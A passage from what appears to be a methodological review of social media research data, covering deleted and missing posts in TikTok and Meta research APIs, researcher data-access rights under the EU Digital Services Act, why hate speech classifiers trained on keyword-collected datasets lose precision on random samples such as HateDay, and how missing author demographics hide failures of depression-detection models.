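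For the late collector, these posts are missing not at random (MNAR). Someone with the original collection could restore the right proportions by weighting each surviving political post by 1/0.54 and every other surviving post by 1/0.79. This assumes that the surviving political posts resemble the ones that vanished, which is false if moderators removed the most extreme videos.

Posts also disappear because users delete them. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, tried to collect every video posted in selected periods of April 2024. About 23% had been deleted when they checked, and another 23% were visible only to their creators. Among videos checked 26 days after posting, 12% were gone, compared with 20% of those checked after 215 days. TikTok reports removing only about 1% of videos, so Steel and colleagues conclude that users deleted most of the deleted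 videos themselves. The private videos are harder to interpret, because some may have been awaiting a scheduled release and never been public.

Platform removals distort audits of the platform's own moderation more than they distort other audits. If a platform deleted the 226 of 1,200 posts flagged by the invented classifier from the first section, a researcher who arrived afterwards would find 830 posts by group A, 20 of them abusive, and 144 by group B, 16 of them abusive. Abuse would seem 4.6 times as common in group B (11.1% against 2.4%), although it was only twice as common before the deletions (20% against 10%). The ratio rises because the classifier catches a smaller share of group B's abuse. The researcher also could not see that the platform had wrongly deleted twice as large a share of acceptable posts from group B as from group A, because those posts would be gone.

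Both companies also require researchers to delete some of the posts they have already stored. Meta sends lists of posts that are no longer valid, and researchers lose access unless they delete those posts and certify that they have done so. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever its API no longer returns. A second team that repeats an analysis a year later will therefore have fewer posts to work with, and probably milder ones. If its results differ, it may be impossible to tell whether the first team made a mistake or the data changed.

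These rules are reasonable for most deletions, which seem to be the users' own. A teenager who takes down an embarrassing video can fairly expect it to disappear from researchers' computers as well. But the same rules cover propaganda that moderators removed after a million plays. Of the TikTok posts that Bekavac and Mayer found missing, between 7.0% and 9.6% had passed a million plays. Researchers can preserve some of the information by counting the posts in each category before deleting any, and by publishing how many they later removed from each. Bekavac and Mayer's 54% and 79% are figures of this kind, and they remain useful without the videos.

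### How researchers detect the gaps

An API does not list what it omits, so finding a gap requires information from somewhere else. The most direct check is to look up posts that the researcher already knows about. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, used data donation, in which people give researchers the records that a platform holds on them, and obtained the addresses of about 260,000 TikTok videos. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. By visiting the videos' public pages with a scraper and repeating the failed requests, they sorted these into three groups:

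- About 36% were no longer public.
- About 18% turned up on later attempts.
- About 46% were public, but the API never returned them.

The last group amounts to one in eight of the donated videos. Some were advertisements, TikTok's own announcements or videos from Canadian accounts, but about 21% of the 70,239 had no clear explanation. The API had no data for any video by some very popular accounts, including the British newspaper The Sun, which had 30 million followers.

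Auditors can mistake a fault in TikTok's API for missing data. Researchers can request up to 100 videos at once, but Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found that when a batch included a deleted video, the API sometimes left out others that were still public. Without repeat requests, their estimate of the gap would have been higher than 18%. Requesting videos one at a time avoids the fault but is slow, because TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day. The team now checks ten known videos daily and publishes the results, so that others can tell a fault in the API from a fault in their own code.

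Looking up known videos tests only what the donors watched. A second check is to run the same search repeatedly, or through different tools. In 2013 Morstatter and colleagues ran 194 pairs of identical searches of Twitter's filtered stream from the United States and Austria. In the median pair, 97.6% of the tweets that either search found appeared in both. This suggests that the stream was consistent, but a filter that always dropped the same tweets would also produce high overlap.

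*WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok videos collected through the platform's API with those collected through Apify, a commercial scraping service. Searches for the same hashtags and keywords throughout August 2025 produced two collections with no videos in common. The main reason seems to be that each tool took a different slice of a huge set of matches. The API returns the newest videos first, so a search for "fyp" (short for "For You page") with a limit of 50,000 videos returned ordinary videos from only six minutes of posting. Apify collects what TikTok's website displays, and its much smaller collection for the same keyword covered about five years or more and consisted of far more popular videos. Researchers would therefore describe TikTok videos very differently depending on which tool they used.

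TikTok's API also has a setting for returning matches in random order. When Jeon and colleagues used it, they received only about a tenth of the videos they had asked for, because the API returned one page of results and gave no way to request the next. They had no complete record to compare with, so they could not tell whether the videos were a random sample.

Steel and colleagues found a way to build a nearly complete record of TikTok videos. Each video has a 64-digit binary ID. From 225,000 known videos, they worked out that the first 32 digits give the second the video was created and the next ten give the millisecond. The last 22 digits have about four million possible combinations, but only 504 were plausible. They requested all 504 for every millisecond between 5 and 6 p.m. UTC on 10 April 2024, or about 1.8 billion IDs, and did the same for one minute of every hour across a day. They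 retrieved 5.2 million videos from the full hour.

The great advantage of this method is that it can estimate how many videos were created, including those since deleted or made private. TikTok's website gives different errors for an ID that never existed, a deleted video and a private one. Steel and colleagues used these errors to estimate that users had created about 12 million videos in that hour, of which roughly 43% were still available months later.

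They put their coverage at over 99%, using a standard estimate of how many ID patterns they had not yet seen. That may be optimistic, because the patterns covered only 91% to 97% of new videos they found through hashtags for Russia, Japan, Australia and India. The collection also took five months and, like Twitter's 1% sample, favours people who post often. It is still a far better basis for estimating prevalence on TikTok than any keyword search, and other researchers can use its published totals to judge how unusual their own samples are.

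### Researchers' legal rights to data

Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for public data under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act if they belong to a non-profit institution and study risks to the EU. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data. Both provisions apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires that at least 10% of the EU's population use them each month. The Commission added Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

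Researchers with a right to apply for data have not always received it. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 responses to a survey of researchers and interviewed 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. Most of the survey's applicants had heard nothing or been rejected, and interviewees complained of refusals without adequate reasons. Respondents volunteered, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, but the Commission has reached similar conclusions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers enough access. It had already provisionally found TikTok and Meta in breach because their procedures were burdensome and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

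Peers explains that a company can respond to a preliminary finding before the European Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can also avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. Meta has done this for part of its case, but the commitments described in the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026) concern how users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. The findings against Meta and TikTok on researcher access still appear to be preliminary.

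The United Kingdom, which is outside the DSA, is considering its own system. In Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026), an independent taskforce recommends clearer legal guidance on scraping public pages, better standards for data donation, and a new statutory body to manage access to platform data.

Scraping can capture posts before they vanish, and Entrena-Serrano and colleagues used it to find gaps in TikTok's API. Data donation is the easiest way to obtain covariates such as age or ethnicity, because researchers can ask donors directly, but people who agree to donate are unlikely to be typical users. A statutory body for researcher access could open up records that neither method reaches, such as a platform's moderation decisions. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (lead author Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already provides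 powers to create a framework for researcher access, but that the new body's governance, funding and technical design have yet to be settled.

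## Why classifiers built on keyword-collected posts fail on ordinary posts

Even a researcher with access to every post on a platform must choose which ones to label before training a classifier to find hate speech. Hateful posts are rare, so labelling a random sample is expensive. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, finding 1,000 hateful examples in a random sample means labelling about 143,000 posts. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three people label each of 9,667 tweets. At that price, labelling 143,000 posts would cost about $74,000.

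Searching for keywords is much cheaper than sampling posts at random. Waseem and Hovy, who published a dataset of about 16,000 tweets in 2016, searched for terms likely to appear alongside abuse, and about a third of their tweets are racist or sexist. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful examples would mean labelling 3,000 posts, at a cost of about $1,550. Researchers went on to use this dataset more often than any other to train classifiers for abusive language, and the failures of those classifiers on ordinary posts are the best documented.

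### What the search leaves out

A keyword search misses hateful posts that contain none of the keywords. For example, a man who writes that he has never had an intelligent conversation with a woman insults women without using an abusive word. To test classifiers on such posts, Rahman and colleagues collected tweets without a keyword filter and then checked which of the hateful ones contained a word from a standard list of hate words. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, caught 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a listed word and 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but two older models caught even fewer, two and one respectively.

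The search also leaves out harmless posts. Many of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy found were about women working as football commentators, so words such as "football", "sport" and "announcer" appear often in their dataset, and almost always in abusive tweets. Across Twitter as a whole, people mostly use these words to talk about football. The search did not collect those ordinary conversations, so a classifier trained on the dataset could not learn that the words are harmless.

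Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 randomly sampled tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. They then removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse and retrained the classifier. Its F1 score on the original dataset fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive.) Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered F1 to 76.3%. Wiegand and colleagues chose the 25 words from the 100 most strongly associated with abusive tweets, so other misleading words probably remained.

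Other collections contain more harmful associations. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. In another, made up of Facebook posts, common Arabic names such as Nahid are strongly associated with abuse. A classifier trained on either could flag people for mentioning their religion or their own name, much as other classifiers flag harmless posts in some dialects.

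### A few authors can supply most of the examples

A small minority of users write most posts (Section 2), and the concentration can be much greater in a dataset of hateful posts. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and that one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that labelling every tweet from one account as sexist, every tweet from another as racist and everything else as acceptable would reach an F1 score of 87%, although this rule would be useless on posts from other accounts.

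Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of the dataset held out from training. With this dataset, the same few authors appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can score well by learning their subjects and turns of phrase. Arango and colleagues showed this with two systems that had published F1 scores above 90%, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and the other by Agrawal and Awekar.

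Arango and colleagues first found two mistakes unrelated to who wrote the tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues had used the test tweets when building the system's numerical representation of words. To balance the classes, Agrawal and Awekar had copied each hateful tweet several times before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could land in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues corrected both mistakes and then ran two harder tests. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes.

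| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| With the mistakes corrected | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Another dataset of tweets | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Same dataset, authors not seen in training | 43.9% | 34.9% |

The last two tests only separate hateful tweets from other tweets, while the first two also separate racism from sexism, so the last two should have been easier. Yet the Agrawal and Awekar system caught 3.5% of the hateful tweets by unseen authors. Recognising authors may not account for the whole drop, because the dataset has so few hateful authors. Putting all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set therefore also separates their topics, which makes the test harder for any system.

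Wiegand and colleagues ran a broader version of the cross-dataset test, training one type of classifier on each of six datasets and testing it on the other five. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5% on its own dataset and between 53% and 62% on the others. Three of the datasets began as random samples, and their creators then raised the share of abusive posts. Two of these are large, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, and a classifier trained on either scored about 85% on the other, only slightly below its score on its own data. The third has only 1,525 posts, and classifiers trained on it and tested on either large dataset, or the reverse, scored between 70% and 76%.

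That contrast supports the view that the collection method matters, but it does not isolate the method's effect, because the six datasets also differ in platform and in how much of their abuse is explicit. Explicit abuse is easier to detect, and the two datasets that transferred well have the most of it. Wiegand and colleagues could not tell whether those two have more because ordinary abuse on social media is mostly explicit or because annotators notice explicit abuse more easily.

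### Precision falls when hateful posts are rare

Even without these faults, a classifier's precision depends on the prevalence of hate speech. The table shows this for 100,000 posts, using a classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of others on every collection.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
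| 30% | 30,000 | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 0.7% | 700 | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |

In general, if *π* is the prevalence,

precision = (*π* × true-positive rate) / (*π* × true-positive rate + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of other posts. The share of its flagged posts that are hateful falls from nearly nine in ten at a prevalence of 30%, roughly that of the Waseem and Hovy dataset, to about one in ten at 0.7%. For half of the flagged posts to be hateful at the lower prevalence, its false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.6% without reducing the share of hateful posts it catches. The flagged share would also be a poor estimate of prevalence, because the classifier would flag 5.5% of posts when only 0.7% are hateful.

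The same arithmetic applies to classifiers that detect signs of illness. In the depression dataset described in section 1, 45% of the users were classed as likely depressed. With the rates above, a classifier tested on those users would have a precision of 93%. If 10% of the users were depressed, its precision would be 64%, so more than a third of the people it identified would not be depressed.

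### HateDay, a random sample of one day's tweets

Measuring how well classifiers work on ordinary posts requires a large random sample with human labels. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample drawn from all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. The collectors saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter had little time to remove any. The sample has 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 drawn at random in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority label was final.

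On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% among tweets from India, 1.0% among tweets in German and 0.2% among tweets from Kenya. Offensive tweets, such as insults and swearing that do not attack someone for belonging to a group, were far more common, with 2.5 times as many as hateful tweets in French and 19 times as many in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested the most downloaded public classifiers for each language, along with two small language models and Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. They used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks posts from most to least hateful. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the share of posts that are hateful. Across all the models, average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of test cases written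 to probe known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers.

For each language, the table gives the scores, in per cent, of the model that did best on HateDay. HateCheck does not cover Indonesian or Turkish.

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 64.3 | 97.2 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
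| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | – | 6.5 |

The best models averaged 23.1% on the five European languages and 9.3% on the other three. High scores on academic datasets did not guarantee high scores on HateDay. The best open-source Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on academic datasets and 3.5% on HateDay. A moderator choosing by the published benchmark would have picked a worse tool than Perspective.

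Part of the drop in average precision from 40% to 9.4% is due to prevalence. Ranking posts equally well produces a lower average precision where hateful posts are rarer, and academic datasets generally have many more of them. A score of 9.4% is about thirteen times what a random ranking would score. Tonneau and colleagues are right that academic tests overstate how useful the models are, but the two percentages alone do not show how much worse the models are at recognising ordinary hate speech.

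Results from HateDay suggest that these classifiers are worse at identifying hate in ordinary posts. Offensive but not hateful tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked as most likely to be hateful in each language or country. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate speech, and some were replies whose meaning depended on the conversation. In ten of the twelve languages and countries, attacks on political groups made up a larger share of the hateful tweets the model missed than of all hateful tweets. Political hate, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin, was also much more common in HateDay than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries.

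Tonneau and colleagues tested whether this mismatch mattered by comparing the groups that academic datasets covered with the groups that people attacked. The best model did better where the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve languages and countries. The number of labelled examples was not significantly related to performance. English has the most labelled data, yet its best model scored only 10.1%.

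Twelve cases is a small sample, and prevalence again complicates the comparison. India had the best score (42.9%) and its targets matched closely, but it also had the most hate speech, which by itself raises average precision. Nigeria is better evidence that the training data matter. Only 0.3% of its tweets were hateful, compared with 0.5% in the United States, but its best model scored 30.9%, while the best American model scored 12.3%. HateDay's annotation guidelines drew partly on the definition of hate speech that the Nigerian classifier's developers had used.

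HateDay covers text from only one platform on one day, and its country samples include only users whose profiles gave a usable location, about a quarter of the total. Random sampling also leaves few hateful tweets to test on, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India. If a model detected half of Kenya's 31, the 95% margin of error on its true-positive rate would be about 18 percentage points.

### How newer models do

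The language models in that test were small even in 2024. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of tweets from the same day and GPT-5.1, a much more capable OpenAI model. It also narrowed the definition of hate speech to match Twitter's policy, which covered attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender but not by politics. The average prevalence of hate speech across the eight languages was 0.29%. In German it was about 0.25%, compared with 1.0% in HateDay, where political attacks made up as much as two-thirds of the hate.

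GPT-5.1 caught a high share of hateful tweets only by flagging many others, so its precision was very low. Some of those false alarms may come from the prompt, which instructed the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group and listed groups defined by age and disability, which the annotators' written definition did not name. A different prompt or one of the stronger models released since might do better. But at a prevalence of 0.29%, a model that catches 80% of hateful tweets must wrongly flag fewer than one in 400 of the others for even half of its flags to be correct. The annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, so their labels may not be accurate enough to confirm an error rate that low.

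Studies that report much better results usually use test sets in which far more of the posts are harmful. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and four other models on Bluesky posts. The commercial models caught between 72% and 98% of the harmful posts and correctly passed between 93% and 99% of the rest. The test used at least 520 posts for each of three labels applied by Bluesky's moderators ("rude", "intolerant" and "threat"), and 786 random posts with no label. Chou and colleagues also calculated these rates only on posts where the human raters were unanimous, which leaves out the hardest cases.

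A model that caught 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flagged 1% of others would have a precision of 98% on a dataset of 520 posts labelled as harmful and 786 unlabelled posts. In a stream where 0.29% of posts were harmful, its precision would be 19%. Bluesky's labels are too incomplete to show the real prevalence of harmful posts. In a sample of 4.3 million English posts, moderators had labelled only 26 as rude, which must be a tiny fraction of the rude ones.

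Newer test sets still use this practice. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) evaluated a new kind of moderation model partly on a Bluesky dataset in which 1,105 of 3,689 posts (30%) are unsafe. Such a dataset is reasonable for comparing how well two models separate safe posts from unsafe ones, but their precision on it is weak evidence of how either would perform on Bluesky itself.

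*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives results at a prevalence between these extremes. Human annotators marked about 7.5% of a sample of 60,668 comments as toxic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, choosing its own cut-off, flagged 27.1%. It caught 74.5% of the comments that people considered toxic but also flagged 23.2% of the others, so only about a fifth of its flags agreed with the human labels. When the researchers set the cut-off so that it flagged 7.5% of comments, that share rose to about 38%, but the model caught only 38% of the toxic comments.

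Newer models seem to transfer better between datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models performed better on datasets other than the one they were trained on. But researchers assembled those datasets for study, so better scores on them do not establish how a model would perform on random posts.

The models are more useful for deciding which posts people should read first. In the 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues, about half of the hateful tweets ranked in the top 3.2%. A moderator reading those tweets would find hate speech in roughly one in twenty, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. In HateDay, reading the top 10% of tweets would have caught between 70% and 90% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries, but for English that would have meant reading 5.1 million tweets a day.

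### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to test on a random sample, even if the training data come from a keyword search. A random test set contains hateful and harmless posts in their natural proportions, so it gives the precision that a platform or researcher would get in practice. Labelling it is expensive because so few of the posts are hateful. At the price Rahman and colleagues paid, finding 200 hateful posts would cost about $15,000 if 0.7% of posts are hateful and $36,000 if 0.29% are. Trained annotators would probably charge more. But the same set can be used to test many models, and the training data can stay cheap.

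The researcher also has to decide whether the sample should represent what people write or what they see. A random sample of posts represents what people write. About two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study received no likes, replies or reposts in their first ten minutes, and 11% of them received 80% of all the engagement with hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues therefore drew a second sample in which tweets with more engagement had a higher chance of selection, and used it to estimate how much exposure to hate speech moderators could prevent. A classifier that misses a few widely shared tweets could score well on the random sample and poorly on the second.

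Splitting the data by author takes much less work. Each author's posts go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, so recognising an author no longer helps the classifier. The researcher needs to know which posts share an author, but dataset publishers often withhold this information. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of one competition for it, the organisers declined, citing European privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language, not users. The Canadian election dataset described in section 1 can't be split this way because it gives each person a new pseudonym in every thread. Publishers could avoid the conflict with privacy by splitting the posts by author themselves and releasing the two parts without identifiers.

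Splitting by date works similarly. The researcher trains on posts written before a certain day and tests on later ones, which matches how platforms use classifiers. A random split can put tweets about the same football broadcast in both the training and test sets, whereas a split by date usually keeps them together. Splitting by date requires accurate timestamps and posts from a long enough period for topics and slang to change. HateDay covers a single day, so it cannot show whether a model's performance would last.

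These splits give a more accurate estimate of performance but do not improve the classifier. To improve it, Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets by other people from a second dataset. The new training set had half as many tweets as the original, but F1 for hateful tweets on a third dataset rose from 21% to 53% for the Badjatiya system and from 22% to 62% for the Agrawal and Awekar system.

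The improvement is smaller than it looks, because both systems began flagging far more tweets of every kind. The Badjatiya system caught 64% of hateful tweets, up from 12.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 58% of the others, up from 4%. About 42% of the tweets in the third dataset were hateful, so a rule that flagged everything would have scored 59%, which beats one system and nearly matches the other. The Agrawal and Awekar system did get better at distinguishing hateful tweets from others, catching 87% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 67.5% of the others, compared with 13% and 6.5% before. Neither system would be usable on a random sample of tweets.

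Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding harmless posts that contain the misleading words. For the Waseem and Hovy dataset, that would mean adding random tweets that mention football, sport, announcers or commentators, very few of which would be abusive. This takes little work and addresses the cause, but it works only for words that someone has noticed, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that the dataset contains others.

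Rahman and colleagues tried to collect tweets without keywords by using pooling, a technique from research on search engines. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing datasets and ran the resulting 25 models on a large random sample of tweets. Any tweet that at least one model scored highly enough went into a pool, and people labelled a random selection from it. In the final set, 14.1% of the tweets were hateful, about twenty times the share in HateDay. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a listed hate word, about 15 did not. No author contributed more than 15 tweets.

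Pooling depends on the datasets whose faults it is meant to correct. If all 25 models miss some kind of hate speech, such as attacks on a group that none of the five datasets covers, the annotators never see it. Tweets that scored below the threshold had no chance of selection, so the pooled tweets cannot be used to estimate prevalence or precision on ordinary posts, and they are better suited to training than to a final test.

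Rahman and colleagues also simulated active learning, which needs only a few labelled examples to start. A model trained on those examples picks the posts it considers most likely to be hateful, people label them, and the model retrains and picks again. In the simulation, this found 80% of the hateful tweets with half of the labelling, but the model chose only from tweets that pooling had already selected. Rahman and colleagues expect active learning to do better when it can choose from the full sample. However, hateful tweets would be much rarer there, and a model that started from a few examples might keep finding similar ones.

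## What happens when authors' characteristics are missing

A random test set with careful labels shows how often a classifier is right about ordinary posts. It can't show whose posts the classifier gets wrong unless the dataset also includes the authors' characteristics, and most datasets don't. The consequences are easier to see in research on detecting mental illness from social media, where reviewers have counted how many studies describe the people who wrote the posts.

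### How few studies describe their authors

*Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of models that look for signs of suicide risk in people's posts. Eight reported basic demographic characteristics. Women outnumbered men in most of the studies that reported gender, making up 63.4% to 100% of those samples. Men die by suicide more often than women in nearly every country, so these models may have learned least about the group most likely to die by suicide.

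Research on depression has the same gap. Of the 36 studies in Phiri, Makowa and colleagues' *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (2025), 18 reported how many people they covered, and only seven of those reported the sex split. Cao, Dai and colleagues reviewed 47 studies in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024). About 80% used non-probability samples, which do not select people or posts at random, and more than 90% relied on English text. Without a random sample or a description of the participants, readers cannot tell whom a study's results apply to.

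A study can report that 70% of its participants were women without reporting how well its model worked for women and for men. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review in which no study took account of any characteristic except age and gender.

Some of these omissions are hard to avoid, because several of the suicide-risk studies used anonymous datasets, and a dataset of individual posts may have no identifiable participants to describe. One response is to use text from outside social media. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, found 45 datasets of interviews, clinical notes, essays and similar material. Clinical records often include diagnoses and treatment histories, which posts lack. But 62.2% of the 45 datasets are in English, and privacy rules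 keep researchers from using many clinical records.

Models that use demographic information may also be more accurate. Phiri and colleagues pooled the published results and found an average correlation with depression of 0.642 for demographic features and 0.545 for language features. However, only three studies had tested demographic features, and the margins of error overlap widely. When researchers collect depressed users and controls separately, the collection method can also create an age difference between the two groups, and a model that uses age will then score well by using that artificial difference.

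### How one average hides a failing group

Suppose a model detects depression with a true-positive rate (also called sensitivity) of 70% in group A and 40% in group B. The table shows the results for 1,000 depressed people in two settings.

| | Depressed people in A | of whom detected | Depressed people in B | of whom detected | Overall true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test dataset | 900 | 630 | 100 | 40 | 67% |
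| Platform where a clinic uses the model | 600 | 420 | 400 | 160 | 58% |

The published figure would be 67%, which is close to the rate for group A and gives almost no information about group B. When the clinic starts using the model, the rate falls to 58% because the groups' shares have changed (subpopulation shift). Without group labels, the clinic might blame changes in slang or a faulty data feed. Labels would have let it predict the 58% from the two separate rates and the make-up of its own users, and see that the model would miss 240 of every 400 depressed people in group B.

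A gap like this can arise when researchers train a model on everyone's text together. Imagine a very simple model that predicts a depression score from one marker, the percentage of a person's words that are "I", "me" or "my". In group A, each extra percentage point goes with a score two points higher. In group B, the marker has no relation to depression. If the marker and the scores have the same average and spread in both groups, fitting a single straight line to everyone gives

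pooled slope = *w* × (slope in A) + (1 − *w*) × (slope in B)

where *w* is group A's share of the people in the training data. If that share is 90%, the pooled slope is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. This is nearly right for group A and quite wrong for group B, whose members get higher scores for writing "I" often and lower ones for writing it rarely, with no basis for either.

The problem gets worse if the groups also differ in how often they use the marker. Suppose that members of group B write "I" one percentage point more often on average, that the average depression score is 7 in both groups, and that the marker's standard deviation within each group is one percentage point. The pooled slope is then about 1.65, and the model predicts an average score of 6.8 for group A and 8.5 for group B. It therefore overestimates group B's average depression while still failing to identify which members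 are depressed.

Modern language models can fit more complex patterns than a straight line. If a text contains clues to its author's background, a model can learn that a word means different things in different kinds of writing. But it needs enough labelled examples from group B, and a dataset may have too few if a tenth of its cases come from B. Developers who do not know the authors' groups cannot check whether the dataset has enough.

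### Depression markers in Black and White Americans' posts

Rai and colleagues recorded race to find out whether known markers of depression work equally well for Black and White Americans. They recruited English speakers in the United States through Qualtrics, a survey company. Participants stated their race, agreed to share their Facebook status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. According to their supplement, 2,121 participants had written at least 300 words on Facebook, of whom 438 were Black. Rai and colleagues then selected 434 Black and 434 White participants with matching distributions of age and gender.

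Across the whole sample, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more, as earlier research had found. When Rai and colleagues separated the participants by race, this pattern held only for White participants. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not rise with depression scores. Real data can therefore contain both complications from the invented example, a marker that works in only one group and a difference in how much the groups use it.

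Rai and colleagues identified 23 topics (sets of words that tend to occur together) that expressed negative emotion and were associated with higher depression scores. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, this association held among White participants but not among Black participants. For the other 18, the difference between the races was not statistically significant, though a study of 868 people could miss modest differences.

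Rai and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's posts and tested each one on both groups. One pair of models used counts of words, phrases and topics, and the other used numerical representations of text from Google's language model BERT. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores.

| Features and training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
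|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words and topics, Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT, White participants | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT, Black participants | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The best model's predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores (the squared correlation) among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants, for whom the model was close to useless. Even 15% is far too little to diagnose anyone, though Rai and colleagues call the model's performance on White participants strong.

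The words-and-topics model trained on Black participants' own posts scored 0.126 on Black participants, slightly below the 0.132 of the model trained on White participants. Recording race exposed the gap, but training a separate model for each race did not close it. In the pooled example, a developer who knew everyone's group could solve the problem by fitting a line for each group, but that works only if the text contains a usable signal for both.

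In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) questions Rai and colleagues' finding that models trained on Black participants did better on White participants than on Black ones, since a model normally does best on people like those it was trained on. Chance may explain some of this. With 434 people in each group, it could easily produce a difference as large as that between 0.204 and 0.126, though not one as large as that between 0.392 and 0.132. Depression may also show less clearly in Black participants' posts, in which case any model would do worse on them, whatever its training data. Wang also criticises Rai and colleagues for using BERT's representations unchanged, since fine-tuning the whole model usually works better. That is a fair reason not to treat 0.058 as the best a language model could do.

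De Freitas (2024) also objects to the choice of model in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, because BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more everyday writing. This might well matter, but the models based on words and topics did not use BERT and showed the same gap. De Freitas adds that posts give a model little context. The typical post in the study was only 10 or 11 words long, but the models used all of a person's posts, and the median Black participant had written about 12,600 words.

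His main argument is that Facebook is a public setting where many people avoid disclosing mental illness, and that Black Americans who face discrimination may have more reason than most to keep it private. Their depression could show in text messages or therapy sessions but not on Facebook. The study cannot rule this out, and Rai and colleagues did not claim that it could. They suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they had not measured, and said their results might apply only to social media. When the study came out, Rai told Penn Medicine that stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media, and that the models might need more data.

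If De Freitas is right, the finding matters less for the psychology of depression but still matters for anyone who wants to screen public posts. A classifier cannot use Facebook posts to find people who keep their depression off Facebook. If a health service used such a classifier to decide whom to contact, it would offer help to fewer of the Black people who needed it, even with a better model.

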